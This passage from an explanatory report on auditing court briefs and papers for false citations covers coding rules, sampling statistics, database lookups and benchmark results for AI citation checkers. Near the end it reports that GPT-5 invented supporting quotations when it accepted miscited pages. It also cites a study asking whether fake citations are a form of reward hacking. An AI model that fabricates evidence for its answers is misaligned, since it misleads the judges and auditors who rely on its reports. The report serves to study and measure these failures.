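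Suppose 40 of the invented court's 1,000 citations could not be checked. The auditor can report ten false citations among the 960 checked, or 1.04%, and add that the rate for all 1,000 is between 1% and 5%.

Typing errors need their own category because a lookup tool can flag them as fabrications. Liu and colleagues found "624 F.3d" where the lawyer meant "642 F.3d", and "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin*. Counting these as fabrications would overstate AI's effect, but leaving them out would hide citations that still need correcting.

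The auditor also needs a rule for what counts as a typing error, because filers may claim that any false citation is one. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, quotes an order about a lawyer who cited a nonexistent 2017 decision, *Henson v. Allison Transmission*. The lawyer said he had meant a real 2008 decision of the same name. The judge refused to work out what the lawyer had intended, which is reasonable when deciding on a penalty, but an auditor has to classify the citation. The auditor could accept a typing error only if the court and year are right and the mistake is a misspelling or a slip of one or two digits. Under that rule, the *Henson* citation is false because the court, date, docket number and database number were all wrong.

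### An example protocol for a court

The protocol below is for a trial court that wants to know how many of its civil briefs contain false citations, and whether the share has grown since ChatGPT's release.

| Decision | Rule |
|---|---|
| Error | A citation is false if the case does not exist, its name and number belong to different cases, the quoted words are not in it, or it does not support the point. Readers record every type that applies. They record wrong page references separately and do not count them as false. |
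| Unit | The main result is the share of briefs with at least one false citation. The second result is the share of citations that are false, counting each cited case once per brief. |
| Frame | The clerk lists every brief for or against a motion in a civil case, including sealed ones. Readers check the first version filed and note any later correction. |
| Scans | Staff transcribe pages that software cannot read, and report how many remain illegible. |
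| Period | The audit covers briefs filed in 2019 and 2025, and reports lawyers and self-represented litigants separately. |
| Outcomes | Each citation is sound, false, a typing error or impossible to check. |
| Non-existence | Readers search one free and one paid database, then ask the clerk of the court named. If they get no clear answer, they record that they could not check the citation. |
| Typing errors | The name, court and year must match a real case that supports the point, apart from a misspelling or a slip of one or two digits in the number. |
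| Readers | Two people classify each citation without seeing the filer's name or each other's answers. A third settles disagreements. |
| Report | The court publishes the rate among citations that readers could check, and the lowest and highest rates possible if the rest were all sound or all false. |

The protocol should also set a minimum level of agreement between the two readers. Raw agreement can be misleading when most citations are sound, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

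κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_o is the share of citations on which the readers agree, and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. If each reader marks 90% of citations as sound, chance alone gives 82% agreement, so readers who agree on 90% have a kappa of only 0.44. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* set a minimum kappa of 0.7 in advance for one of its categories, but its lead author labelled every citation alone, which the paper reports as a weakness.

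The court should set every rule in the table, and the minimum kappa, before anyone looks at the sampled briefs. Suppose the invented court's 1,000 citations include ten false ones, 15 typing errors and 40 that nobody could check. An auditor who chose the rules afterwards could report 1%, 2.5% or 6.5%, and defend any of them. The auditor could pick a convenient answer just as easily by choosing the years, the exclusions from the frame and the unit afterwards.

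Some problems appear only when people start reading, so the court should first try the rules on a few dozen briefs that it will not use in the audit. If it still has to change a rule later, it should record the change and publish the result under both versions. İlter added a category for "likely fabricated" references during the final review, and reports the fabrication rate both with it (0.14%) and without it (0.10%). The court can decide later which software to use and in what order readers take the briefs, as long as it treats both years the same way.

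## Choosing the sample

An auditor who cannot check a whole archive has to decide how many documents to read and which ones, and both choices depend on the aim. A court that only wants to know whether it has a problem needs a sample large enough to turn up one false citation. A court that wants to know how common false citations are needs a random sample, usually a bigger one. A court that wants to correct as many false citations as its resources allow should read the most suspicious briefs first. A sample designed for one of these aims often works poorly for the others.

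Financial auditors have faced the same choices for decades, and their official standards cover most of the method. The arithmetic also works for citations, but the tolerable error rates in those standards mostly do not apply.

### Finding at least one error

Suppose a share p of the briefs in an archive contain a false citation. A brief drawn at random is sound with probability 1 − p, and n briefs drawn at random are all sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one bad brief, that probability has to be 5% or less, which gives the sample size:

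n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

Here, ln is the natural logarithm, and the auditor rounds n up.

| Share of briefs with a false citation | Briefs to check for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 1 in 277, a rate that comes up again in the audits of scientific papers | 829 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Auditors call this discovery sampling. *Using Statistical Sampling* (1992), from the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommends it for very rare problems such as fraud. The formula assumes a large archive. In a small one, each sound record the auditor sets aside makes the next more likely to be wrong, so a smaller sample is enough. If five records in 500 are wrong, a rate of 1%, GAO's table gives a sample of 225, compared with 299 from the formula.

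The auditor can stop at the first false citation, which will take about 25 briefs on average if 4% of briefs are bad. One false citation proves that the archive isn't clean, but it is weak evidence of how many more there are. The 1992 guide is therefore wrong to add that one error proves the rate is at least as high as the one the auditor specified. An auditor who checks 299 briefs has a 26% chance of finding a bad one even if the true rate is only 0.1%.

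An auditor should also be wary of copying sample sizes from a manual. When the auditor expects no errors, GAO's *Financial Audit Manual* (2026) gives a sample of 45 items at 90% confidence and 58 at 95%. Both figures assume an error rate of up to 5% is tolerable. That may be reasonable for invoices that lack an official's initials, the manual's example of an error, but a court would probably not tolerate false citations in one brief out of 20. If 1% of briefs had false citations, a sample of 45 would include none of them 64% of the time.

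### When the sample contains no errors

The same formula, solved for p, gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. If the auditor checks n briefs and finds nothing wrong, any rate for which (1 − p)ⁿ is below 5% is hard to believe. At the limit, n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, an auditor who checks 300 briefs and finds them all sound can be 95% confident that the rate of unsound briefs is below about 1%. After 1,000 sound briefs, the limit is about 0.3%.

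The rule matches an example in *AS 2315*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed American companies. In the example, an auditor who finds no errors in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true error rate above 5% is acceptably low. The rule gives the same limit, since 3/60 is 5%. Two or more errors in 60 make that risk unacceptably high. The example doesn't cover a single error, which would put the upper limit at about 7.7%.

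GAO's manual forbids auditors from extending a sample and judging it by the same table. At 90% confidence, the table accepts no errors in 45 items or one error in 78. An auditor who planned to check 45 briefs and found one error therefore can't read 33 more and pass the archive if those are clean. That second chance would raise the probability of passing an archive in which 5% of the briefs are bad from 10% to about 14%. The auditor should set the sample size beforehand or, as GAO advises, consult a sampling specialist before extending it.

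These figures hold only if the checker recognises every false citation in the sample. If the checker misses some, the archive will look cleaner than it is, and a larger sample won't correct that.

### Estimating how common the errors are

To estimate prevalence, the auditor draws briefs at random and divides the number of bad ones by the number drawn. Another random sample would give a slightly different answer, so the auditor also reports a confidence interval. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of samples.

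The interval in most introductory textbooks is:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

where p̂ is the share of bad briefs in the sample. It works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If the auditor finds no errors, it gives a margin of zero, as if the sample had proved the archive perfect. If the auditor finds two bad briefs in 400, its lower end is below zero.

Two other methods avoid this. The Wilson interval starts from each possible true rate p and asks whether the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that p itself would produce. The interval contains every rate that passes:

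(p̂ + z²/2n ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The 95% Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. Its upper end is the error rate at which a sample would contain the observed number of errors or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Its lower end is the error rate at which a sample would contain that number or more only 2.5% of the time.

| Method | No bad briefs in 400 | Two bad briefs in 400 |
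|---|---|---|
| Textbook formula | 0% to 0% | −0.19% to 1.19% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.95% | 0.14% to 1.80% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.92% | 0.06% to 1.79% |

The Clopper–Pearson interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, and often more, so it tends to be wider than necessary. The Wilson interval's coverage is closer to 95% on average but can drop below that when the true rate is very near zero. Either is acceptable for a court, as long as the auditor chooses one before seeing the results. For a clean sample of 400, the rule of three gives a limit of 0.75%, lower than either figure in the table, because it puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, while a two-sided interval splits that risk evenly between the two sides. The auditor should say which kind of limit the report uses.

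To plan the size of the sample, the auditor can turn the textbook formula round. For a margin of E:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / E²

If about 1.4% of briefs are bad, estimating that rate with a margin of error of half a percentage point takes a sample of roughly 2,100 briefs. Halving the margin takes about four times as many. The size of the archive hardly matters unless the sample is a large part of it, which is why PCAOB lists population size as having almost no effect on sample size. A court with 400,000 briefs needs about the same sample as one with 40,000.

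To compare two years, the auditor needs a sample from each. Suppose the auditor finds two bad briefs among 1,000 from 2019 and 14 among 1,000 from 2025. The estimated increase is 1.2 percentage points, with a margin of roughly 0.8 points either way. This is good evidence that the rate rose, but the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 2 points.

### Sampling lawyers and self-represented litigants separately

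An auditor who knows something about the briefs in advance can sort them into groups, called strata, and sample each group separately. The court protocol already reports briefs from lawyers and self-represented litigants separately, so those are the obvious strata.

This example uses assumed figures because nobody has measured the real rates. A court holds 10,000 briefs from self-represented litigants, of which 4% contain a false citation, and 30,000 from lawyers, of which 0.5% do. In total, 550 of the 40,000 briefs, or 1.375%, contain one. The auditor can check 1,000 briefs.

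A simple approach is to sample in proportion, with 250 briefs from self-represented litigants and 750 from lawyers. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, instead takes more from strata that are large or varied:

n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_h S_h

n_h is the sample from stratum h, N_h is the number of briefs in it, and S_h is its standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no question is √(p_h(1 − p_h)). Here S is 0.196 for self-represented litigants and 0.0705 for lawyers. Multiplying by the number of briefs gives 1,960 and 2,116, so the 1,000 briefs split into about 481 and 519.

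| Design | Self-represented litigants | Lawyers | Margin for the whole archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | About 250 | About 750 | ±0.72 points |
| Proportional strata | 250 | 750 | ±0.72 points |
| Neyman allocation | 481 | 519 | ±0.63 points |

Neyman allocation saves only about 300 briefs, since a simple random sample would need about 1,300 to match its result, and proportional strata save almost nothing. GAO's 1992 guide likewise says that stratifying is usually not worth the extra work for yes-or-no questions. In its example of payroll errors at three military bases, the error rates in the first samples were 45%, 5% and 20%. Even with differences that large, Neyman allocation needed 797 records to reach a margin of two points, compared with 910 for a proportional sample. Stratifying helps much more with sums of money, because a few items can be hundreds of times larger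 than the rest. In the guide's example of shipping costs, stratifying cut the margin on the average saving from $25.73 to $5.78 with about the same number of shipments.

Neyman allocation also depends on guesses about the rates. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If both groups in the example had the same rate, the 481–519 split would give a margin of ±0.80 points, wider than an ordinary random sample would give. A small pilot sample is a better source for the guesses than a count of caught cases such as Pfefferkorn's.

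Forgetting to weight the results does. Suppose the auditor finds 19 bad briefs among the 481 and three among the 519. Adding them together gives 22 in 1,000, or 2.2%. That is too high, because self-represented litigants filed a quarter of the archive but make up almost half of the sample. The auditor has to multiply each group's rate by its share of the archive:

0.25 × 3.95% + 0.75 × 0.58% = 1.42%

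A better reason to use strata is to get a reliable figure for each group. With 481 briefs from self-represented litigants, the margin of error around their 4% rate is ±1.75 points. The lawyers' figure is much less reliable, because the auditor can expect only two or three bad briefs among their 519, and the margin of ±0.61 points is larger than the rate itself. A court that mainly wants to know about lawyers should read far more of their briefs than the Neyman split assigns.

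### Several citations from the same brief

The formulas so far treat each sampled unit as independent evidence. That is reasonable when the auditor counts briefs and draws each one at random. But if the auditor counts citations, ten citations from one brief provide less evidence than ten from different briefs, because a filer who trusted a chatbot for one citation may well have trusted it for others.

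The invented court from the previous section has 100 briefs with ten citations each, and its ten false citations are in four briefs. Suppose those four contain four, three, two and one. Someone who picks one of the false citations at random and then another citation from the same brief has a 22% chance of picking a second false one, compared with 1% for a citation from the whole archive. Statisticians express this likeness as the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is zero if citations in a brief are no more alike than any others and one if they are always all sound or all false. Here:

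ρ = (0.222 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.01) = 0.21

The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of the estimate. If the auditor takes m citations from each brief, it is:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten citations a brief, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.21, or about 2.9. In a large archive like this one, a sample of 1,000 citations from 100 briefs would therefore be only as precise as about 340 independent citations. An auditor who ignored the clustering would report a margin of error of ±0.6 points when the correct margin is about ±1.1.

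The auditor could instead draw the 1,000 citations from 500 briefs, two from each. The design effect would then fall to 1.21, making the sample equivalent to about 830 independent citations. Long documents can have a much larger design effect. The survey papers that İlter checked have about 180 references each, so checking them all would give a design effect of about 4.6 even if ρ were only 0.02.

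GAO advises auditors who have the choice to take more clusters and fewer items from each, and suggests at least 30 clusters as a rule of thumb. The limit is cost, because every new brief takes time to obtain and open. If c₁ is the cost of adding a brief and c₂ the cost of checking one citation, the most efficient number of citations per brief is:

m = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Suppose it takes 20 minutes to obtain a brief and 10 to check a citation. With a ρ of 0.21, the auditor should take about 3 citations from each brief. With a ρ of 0.02, the auditor should take about 10, because another citation from the same brief is then nearly as informative as one from a new brief.

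This advice applies only when the result is a rate per citation. The court protocol's main result is a rate per brief, so readers have to check every citation in each brief they draw. If a brief has one false citation among ten, an auditor who checks only three will miss it 70% of the time. The same sample can also provide the protocol's rate per citation, but the auditor has to calculate its margin of error treating each brief as a cluster.

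If a court keeps its old paper briefs in boxes, an auditor may want to draw a sample of boxes first and then draw briefs from each. Briefs in one box may share a judge, a month or a busy local lawyer, so the same design effect applies. An auditor who pulls briefs from the nearest boxes does not have a random sample. GAO accepts selection from file drawers only if the auditor has established that the drawers contain the whole population.

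### Reading the riskiest briefs first

Random samples are an inefficient way to find errors. In the assumed archive of 40,000 briefs, a random sample of 1,000 would contain about 14 that need correction. An auditor who wants to correct the record will do better by starting with the briefs most likely to be wrong.

Known cases suggest signs to look for, such as a filer who has been caught before or a party without a lawyer. Suppose 2,000 of the 40,000 briefs show such signs, and 200 of these are bad. The remaining 38,000 would then contain the other 350 bad briefs.

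| How the auditor picks 1,000 briefs | Bad briefs found, on average | Margin for the whole archive |
|---|---|---|
| All at random | 14 | ±0.72 points |
| All from the 2,000 risky briefs | 100 | No estimate possible |
| 500 from the risky briefs and 500 from the rest, at random within each | 55 | ±0.80 points |

The second design finds seven times as many errors as the first. It also shows that 10% of the risky briefs are bad, but it doesn't measure the error rate among the other 38,000. Applying that 10% to the whole archive would give 4,000 bad briefs instead of 550. GAO's manual says it is incorrect to project the results of a targeted selection to items that the auditor did not test. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), the British version of the international standard on audit sampling, says that results from one stratum apply only to that stratum.

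An auditor can still estimate prevalence from a targeted selection if every brief in the archive had some chance of selection and the auditor knows that chance. Each bad brief then counts as one divided by its chance of selection. In the third design, a risky brief had a one in four chance, so each bad one counts as four. Each of the remaining briefs had a one in 76 chance, so a bad one counts as 76. If the auditor finds 50 bad briefs in the first group and five in the second, the estimate is 50 × 4 + 5 × 76, or 580 bad briefs, which is 1.45% of the archive. The second design doesn't allow this calculation because most of the archive had no chance of selection.

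The mixed design is slightly less precise than a purely random one but finds four times as many errors, so it will often suit a court that wants both an estimate and a list of briefs to correct. Most of its uncertainty comes from the five bad briefs outside the risky group, because one more or one fewer would change the estimate by 76. The auditor could also check all 2,000 risky briefs and sample only the rest. GAO's manual allows this kind of combination, using the example of an auditor who examines every inventory item worth more than $10 million and samples the others.

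The random part of the sample can also reveal kinds of filer that the signs of risk miss. Those signs come from cases that somebody noticed, so an audit based on them alone would keep finding the same kinds of filer. For the same reason, if a program flags suspicious briefs, the auditor also needs a random sample of the briefs it did not flag.

### Drawing the sample

In a random sample, every brief has a known chance of selection. If an auditor flicks through a docket and picks briefs without any pattern in mind, the standards call this haphazard selection. The PCAOB accepts it for some audits, but the chance of selecting each brief is unknown, so the auditor can't calculate a valid margin of error. To publish a prevalence estimate, the auditor should number every brief in the sampling frame and use software to select the sample at random.

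The simplest way to draw the sample is to put the whole list in random order and work down from the top. If the money runs out after 700 briefs, those 700 are still a random sample, as long as the contents of the briefs didn't influence the decision to stop. If the auditor saves the program that shuffled the list and the random seed it used, someone else can reproduce the draw.

If a sampled brief does not belong in the frame, perhaps because a clerk recorded a letter as a brief, the auditor can replace it with the next on the list. A brief that is merely hard to find or read must stay in the sample. All three standards generally require financial auditors to treat an item they cannot examine as an error, which corresponds to the upper end of the range reported under the court protocol. This stricter rule suits an auditor deciding whether to rely on a company's records, but the range is more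 informative for estimating prevalence because an old citation that nobody can check is usually genuine.

The auditor may also be pressed to exclude an error as an anomaly. A court might argue that one reckless lawyer wrote all the bad briefs in the sample and that the rest of the archive is fine. The FRC's standard lets an auditor treat an error as an anomaly only in extremely rare circumstances, after extra work to show with a high degree of certainty that it doesn't affect the rest of the population. The reckless lawyer's errors would rarely qualify, because the sample may have missed other lawyers like that one, and the formulas already account for the chance of drawing one.

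### Can an auditor sample documents that are all different?

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, argues that statistical methods do not apply to documents written by generative AI. Williams contrasts generating documents with technology-assisted review, in which software sorts a large collection to find documents relevant to a lawsuit. Courts have accepted that software for over a decade because lawyers can measure its reliability. The collection is fixed, people can check a sample of it at reasonable cost, and the standard the software has to meet is a rate. A generated document, Williams writes, is "a particular writing, not a sample from a space of writings", so a lawyer who finds one brief sound cannot reliably infer anything about the next. Checking a brief properly may take as much work as writing it, and a single invented case in a filed brief is a different kind of failure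 from missing 5% of relevant documents.

The objection is strong for the lawyers Williams is writing about, who need to know how far to trust a tool. The tool may change from month to month, each task differs from the last, and there is no complete list of everything it might write.

The briefs in an archive, by contrast, already exist, the clerk can list them, and each one either contains a false citation or does not. Williams credits these conditions, a closed population and a known denominator, with making technology-assisted review measurable. The briefs also don't have to resemble one another, because the probabilities in this section come from the auditor's random draw, not from any theory of how the briefs were written. The probabilities therefore hold equally for briefs written by chatbots, lawyers or both.

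The objection is partly right. The prevalence in an existing archive doesn't predict the rate among next year's briefs, which people may write with other tools. Checking whether a case exists takes little work, but checking whether it supports a subtle legal point takes much more. Williams also notes that a document doesn't show which authorities its author left out, so an audit of citations will not measure omissions.

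A low error rate doesn't show that any particular brief is sound. Even if only 0.5% of lawyers' briefs are bad, a judge about to rely on one still has to check it. For some records, a court may decide that even one undetected false citation is too many. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any items for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. In a court, the strongest candidates for individual checking are the judges' own orders, since there are fewer of them than briefs and other people rely on them more.

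## Checking a citation against its source

Checking a citation means finding the source and comparing it with what the document says about it. Two real citations, one legal and one scientific, show how this works and where it can go wrong. The legal citation is in a federal appeal brief in *McCarthy v. Fuller*, which quotes two phrases from "*Mohawk*, 130 S. Ct. at 608-09". Liu and colleagues used the passage to test an AI checker. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* by Badalova and Mayr (2026) contains the scientific citation, which refers to "Fabricated citations", a 2026 *Lancet* article by Topaz and four co-authors.

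### Finding the source

The checker begins by copying the citation and the sentence it supports. An AI model doing the copying may change a name or number, so Liu and colleagues accepted only text that appeared word for word in the brief. The *Mohawk* citation is a short form, which gives the page of the quotation but not the first page of the decision. The checker also needs the first page, which is usually in a full citation earlier in the brief. The *Lancet* reference includes a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, but a space splits it in text extracted from Badalova and Mayr's paper. A program that stops at the space will read only "10.1016/S0140-673".

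Next, the checker looks up the identifier. In the test, GPT-5 searched CourtListener for "130 S. Ct. 608" and found nothing, because CourtListener looks up cases by their first page. It then tried page 599 and found *Mohawk Industries v. Carpenter*, a Supreme Court decision from 2009. The incomplete DOI would also fail, although the article is real.

CourtListener's service returns different codes for different kinds of failure. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup* documentation, code 404 means that a citation has a valid form but no match in the database. Code 400 means that the service does not recognise the series of law reports, as in "33 Umbrella 422", and code 300 means that several cases match. The service looks up only 250 citations per request and marks the rest with code 429, so an auditor who treated every code except success as "not found" would count citations the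 service had never looked up as suspicious. Small differences in style rarely cause a failure. According to Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup API* (2024), the developers analysed over 50 million citations to find variant names of law reports, such as "US" for "U.S."

If the lookup finds a work, the checker compares its title, names and date with those in the citation. Exact matching rejects genuine citations that contain abbreviations or typos, but loose matching can confuse two works. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* used a program that scores how similar two papers are in meaning. At the chosen threshold, the program matched all 30 pairs of known near-duplicates, but it also matched three of six pairs of different papers on related subjects. A person should therefore review partial matches. The same study treats a wrong detail as an ordinary error if the reference still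 leads to the intended work, and as fabrication if it identifies a different one.

If the first database has no match, the checker tries another. A brief in a different appeal cited *Walters v. Benedict College*, 2006 WL 644442, where "WL" marks a Westlaw number. GPT-5 did not find that number in CourtListener, but it searched the web and found a document from a federal case begun in 2014 that cites the same decision. GPT-5 then searched Google Scholar and found no match. The document is still good evidence that the decision exists, since lawyers and judges were not using chatbots then.

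A similar hit in a recent document would be much weaker evidence, because one filer can copy another's invented case. A search for *Varghese*, the fake decision from *Mata*, now leads to many pages that discuss it. Google Scholar entries marked "[CITATION]" can mislead in a similar way, because they may show only that other works list the title.

### What the databases cover

According to Free Law Project's *API Included in Memberships* (2026), CourtListener has over nine million decisions from more than 2,000 courts. The database has about twice as many citations as decisions because one decision can have several. *Mohawk*, for example, is cited as both 558 U.S. 100 and 130 S. Ct. 599.

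| Database | What it covers | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| CourtListener | American court decisions, free of charge | Many Westlaw and Lexis numbers, and some official page numbers |
| Westlaw and Lexis | American decisions, including many unpublished ones, with page numbers | Some unpublished decisions, and readers without a subscription |
| CanLII | Decisions from all Canadian jurisdictions, free of charge | Some decisions from before about 2001 |
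| Crossref | Works whose publishers register DOIs with it | Works without a DOI, or with one from another registry |
| OpenAlex | Scholarly works in all fields, combined from many sources | Mistakes and gaps in the records it combines |
| PubMed | Biomedicine and related sciences | Most other fields, and many books |

Most of the genuine citations that Liu and colleagues could not find in CourtListener used Westlaw or Lexis numbers. CourtListener may hold the same decision without that number, so the checker should also search by case name and docket number. According to Vaquill's *CourtListener Citation Lookup API Guide*, the lookup doesn't handle statutes, law journals or references such as "id." (the source just cited), so auditors need another way to check those.

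Some commercial checkers have the same trouble with Westlaw and Lexis numbers, according to LawSites' *Clearbrief Launches Cite Check Report* (2025). Clearbrief, which sells a checker, says it has solved the problem by matching Westlaw numbers to its own database. ABA Journal recommends finding out which databases a tool uses, and an auditor should do this before buying one.

An Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII". American courts can't assume this because no free American database is as complete. But as of May 2026, CanLII did not let AI agents search it, so an auditor in Canada would need special permission or people to do the searches.

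Akarajaradwong and colleagues allowed for gaps of this kind when they tested AI models on Thai law. They left out any citation that they could not confirm or rule out using their collection of statutes. Of the 19,815 citations they counted as invented, 3,606 named a real law but a section it does not have, so checking only the law's name would have missed them.

### Reading the source

The checker then opens the source itself, since a search result or summary may leave out the relevant passage. CourtListener's copy of *Mohawk* has the full text but no page numbers. In Liu and colleagues' tests, 19.9% of the decisions that the AI checkers retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers.

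To test a quotation, the checker searches the text for the exact words, allowing for differences in line breaks, brackets and quotation marks. GPT-5 confirmed both phrases from the *McCarthy* brief, "swallow the final judgment rule" and "institutional costs", but could not confirm that they were on pages 608 and 609. A search result gave page 608 for the phrase about costs, but page 605 for the "swallow" passage. The page reference remains unconfirmed until a reader checks a copy with official page numbers, but it may still be correct.

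Testing the claim takes more judgment. In *Mohawk*, the Supreme Court refused to allow immediate appeals against orders to disclose a client's confidential communications with a lawyer. In the *McCarthy* brief, the lawyer argues that an immediate appeal in that case would not cause the harms that the two phrases describe. *Mohawk* supports the claim that such appeals can be harmful, but the lawyer is the one arguing that this appeal would not be. A reader who expected *Mohawk* to support the whole sentence might wrongly conclude that the brief misrepresents the case.

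Some citations are not meant to support a point. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) worked with three legal analysts to separate citations that directly support a point from those that recount a case's history or give background and contrast. About 70% were direct support. An auditor should sort citations this way first, or the checker may flag a case that the record's author cited as a counterexample.

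Badalova and Mayr cite the *Lancet* article as evidence of a substantial increase in fabricated citations, so a reader should check that it gives rates for more than one year, calculated in the same way. As Badalova and Mayr note, the article doesn't prove that AI wrote all of those citations, so it would not support that claim.

Finally, a person classifies the citation under the audit's written rules. Under the court protocol, the *Mohawk* citation would be sound, with an unconfirmed page reference. If the reader finds the yearly rates, the *Lancet* reference would be sound too, despite the space in its DOI.

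The adjudicator should keep the search terms, the date and a copy of the relevant page, because search tools change. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* reports that its AI checker failed to confirm some real works because its web searches deteriorated during the study. An auditor can watch for this by mixing citations known to be genuine into each batch.

### The LePhantomCite benchmark

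Liu and colleagues built a test called LePhantomCite to measure how well AI models can do this work. It contains 1,300 excerpts with 4,499 citations, of which 1,107 are false. A thousand excerpts come from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, and the researchers inserted errors into half of them. The other 300 are AI models' statements of what a decision held. The researchers checked these by hand against Westlaw and confirmed only 42 as correct.

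| Error type | Number | How the researchers made it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 158 | They combined an invented series of law reports with random numbers, as in "446 Cal. Rptr. 4th 183" |
| Case name mismatch | 189 | They swapped the name or number with that of another real case |
| Wrong page reference | 177 | They substituted an earlier page of the same decision |
| Misquotation | 167 | An AI model replaced one or two words with synonyms |
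| Misrepresented source | 416 | An AI model changed the legal point, or had misstated the decision in the 300 extra excerpts |

They tested the models on 390 of the excerpts. Most of the models ran in a system that let them search CourtListener and the web and read court decisions, for up to 30 steps per excerpt. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used its own system with similar tools. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of false citations that a checker flags. Precision is the share of the checker's flags that are correct.

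| Checker | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 without search tools | 36.9% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5 with search tools | 40.8% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search tools | 16.9% | 66.9% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.8 | 76.1% | 62.8% |

GPT-5 found more errors than Claude Code, but about six in ten of its flags were wrong, compared with about a quarter of Claude Code's. Claude Code missed more than a third of the errors. GPT-5 would suit an auditor with enough staff to review many false alarms. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false, so precision would be much lower in an archive where nearly all are sound.

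The overall figures hide large differences between types of error. The table gives recall from the latest version of the paper.

| Error type | GPT-5 | Claude Code | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | 100% | 93.5% | 100% |
| Case name mismatch | 100% | 83.8% | 100% |
| Wrong page reference | 52.8% | 3.6% | 18.9% |
| Misquotation | 95.2% | 71.7% | 78.6% |
| Misrepresented source | 83.2% | 66.4% | 60.3% |

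In their May 2026 blog post, the researchers reported 18.2% for GPT-5 on wrong page references. The newer figure is much higher, but it has a margin of error of about 16 points either way. All the checkers did badly on this type of error, largely because free databases often lack page numbers.

The perfect scores on non-existent citations may overstate performance in practice, because the researchers used series of law reports that do not exist, while chatbots usually name real ones. *Varghese* had a plausible number that led to another case, so it is more like a case name mismatch. GPT-5 caught all of the case name mismatches too, so it would probably have caught *Varghese*.

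A checker can also run out of steps. In 36.7% of the missed errors that the researchers examined, GPT-5 used up its 30 steps before finishing, often after repeating a search that had already failed. The excerpts typically contain only two citations, and a full brief may have dozens, so an auditor would probably get better results by giving the model one citation at a time.

### When a real case is missing from the database

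The test included 132 genuine citations that CourtListener's lookup could not find. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of them as false, compared with 25.0% for GPT-5 and about 11% for Claude Code. The weaker models seem to have treated a missing record as proof that the case did not exist. In an audit, that mistake would do the most harm to lawyers who cite unpublished decisions.

GPT-5 usually kept searching, and confirmed 40 of the 132 through other sources, such as later decisions that cite the same case. It left 33 undecided. Claude Code often searched for the decision's content instead of its number. That can show that the decision exists, but not that the Westlaw or Lexis number in the brief belongs to it.

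No results on LePhantomCite appear to have been published for a model newer than Opus 4.8. Stronger models have come out since, so a checker built today may do better, but it still can't look up a page number that is missing from its database.

### Tools for checking scientific references

Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had checked every reference by hand and found 33 with problems, including wrong titles, mismatched authors, faulty DOIs and works they could not verify. Not all 33 were fabricated, so the results measure how well the tools find faulty references of any kind.

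| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references flagged (of 71) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 | 51% |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 | 47% |

RefChecker missed only one faulty reference, but it flagged half of the sound ones. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms but missed 15 of the 33 faulty references. It searches local copies of three databases that mostly cover computer science and related fields, while the other tools search at least three broader ones, including Crossref and OpenAlex. Searching more databases did not prevent false alarms, since Hallucinator uses nine or more and still flagged 28 sound references.

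Many false alarms start before the search, when a program misreads a PDF. It may join two references or lose part of a title, and then no database will have a match. HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one computational linguistics association, which may explain why it flagged three-quarters of the sound references. An auditor can reduce these errors by using the publisher's structured reference list where one exists.

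The test is too small to rank the tools reliably. One document supplied 26 of the 33 faulty references, so a tool that handled its layout well would score well overall. But all five tools flagged many correct references, which supports Badalova and Mayr's advice to use them for a first pass and check every flag by hand.

### Real sources that do not support the claim

AI checkers are much better at spotting a citation to the wrong case than at judging whether the right case supports a claim. Verma tested 14 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on about 2,000 citations from court opinions and 750 from briefs. Verma gave the models the passage and the text of the cited page, or of the whole decision if the citation gave no page, and asked whether the cited text supported the point. Unlike the LePhantomCite systems, these models did not have to find anything themselves.

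When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When he changed only the page number within the right case, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models had the text of the wrong page, so missing page numbers cannot explain these failures.

In one example, an opinion quotes a decision about a Trump casino for the rule that statements must be read in context. Verma changed the cited page from 364 to 371, which discusses competition between Atlantic City casinos. GPT-5 accepted the citation and supported its answer with a sentence that is not on the page. It made up supporting text in about two-thirds of the errors it missed. An adjudicator should therefore never accept a model's explanation without finding the quoted words in the source.

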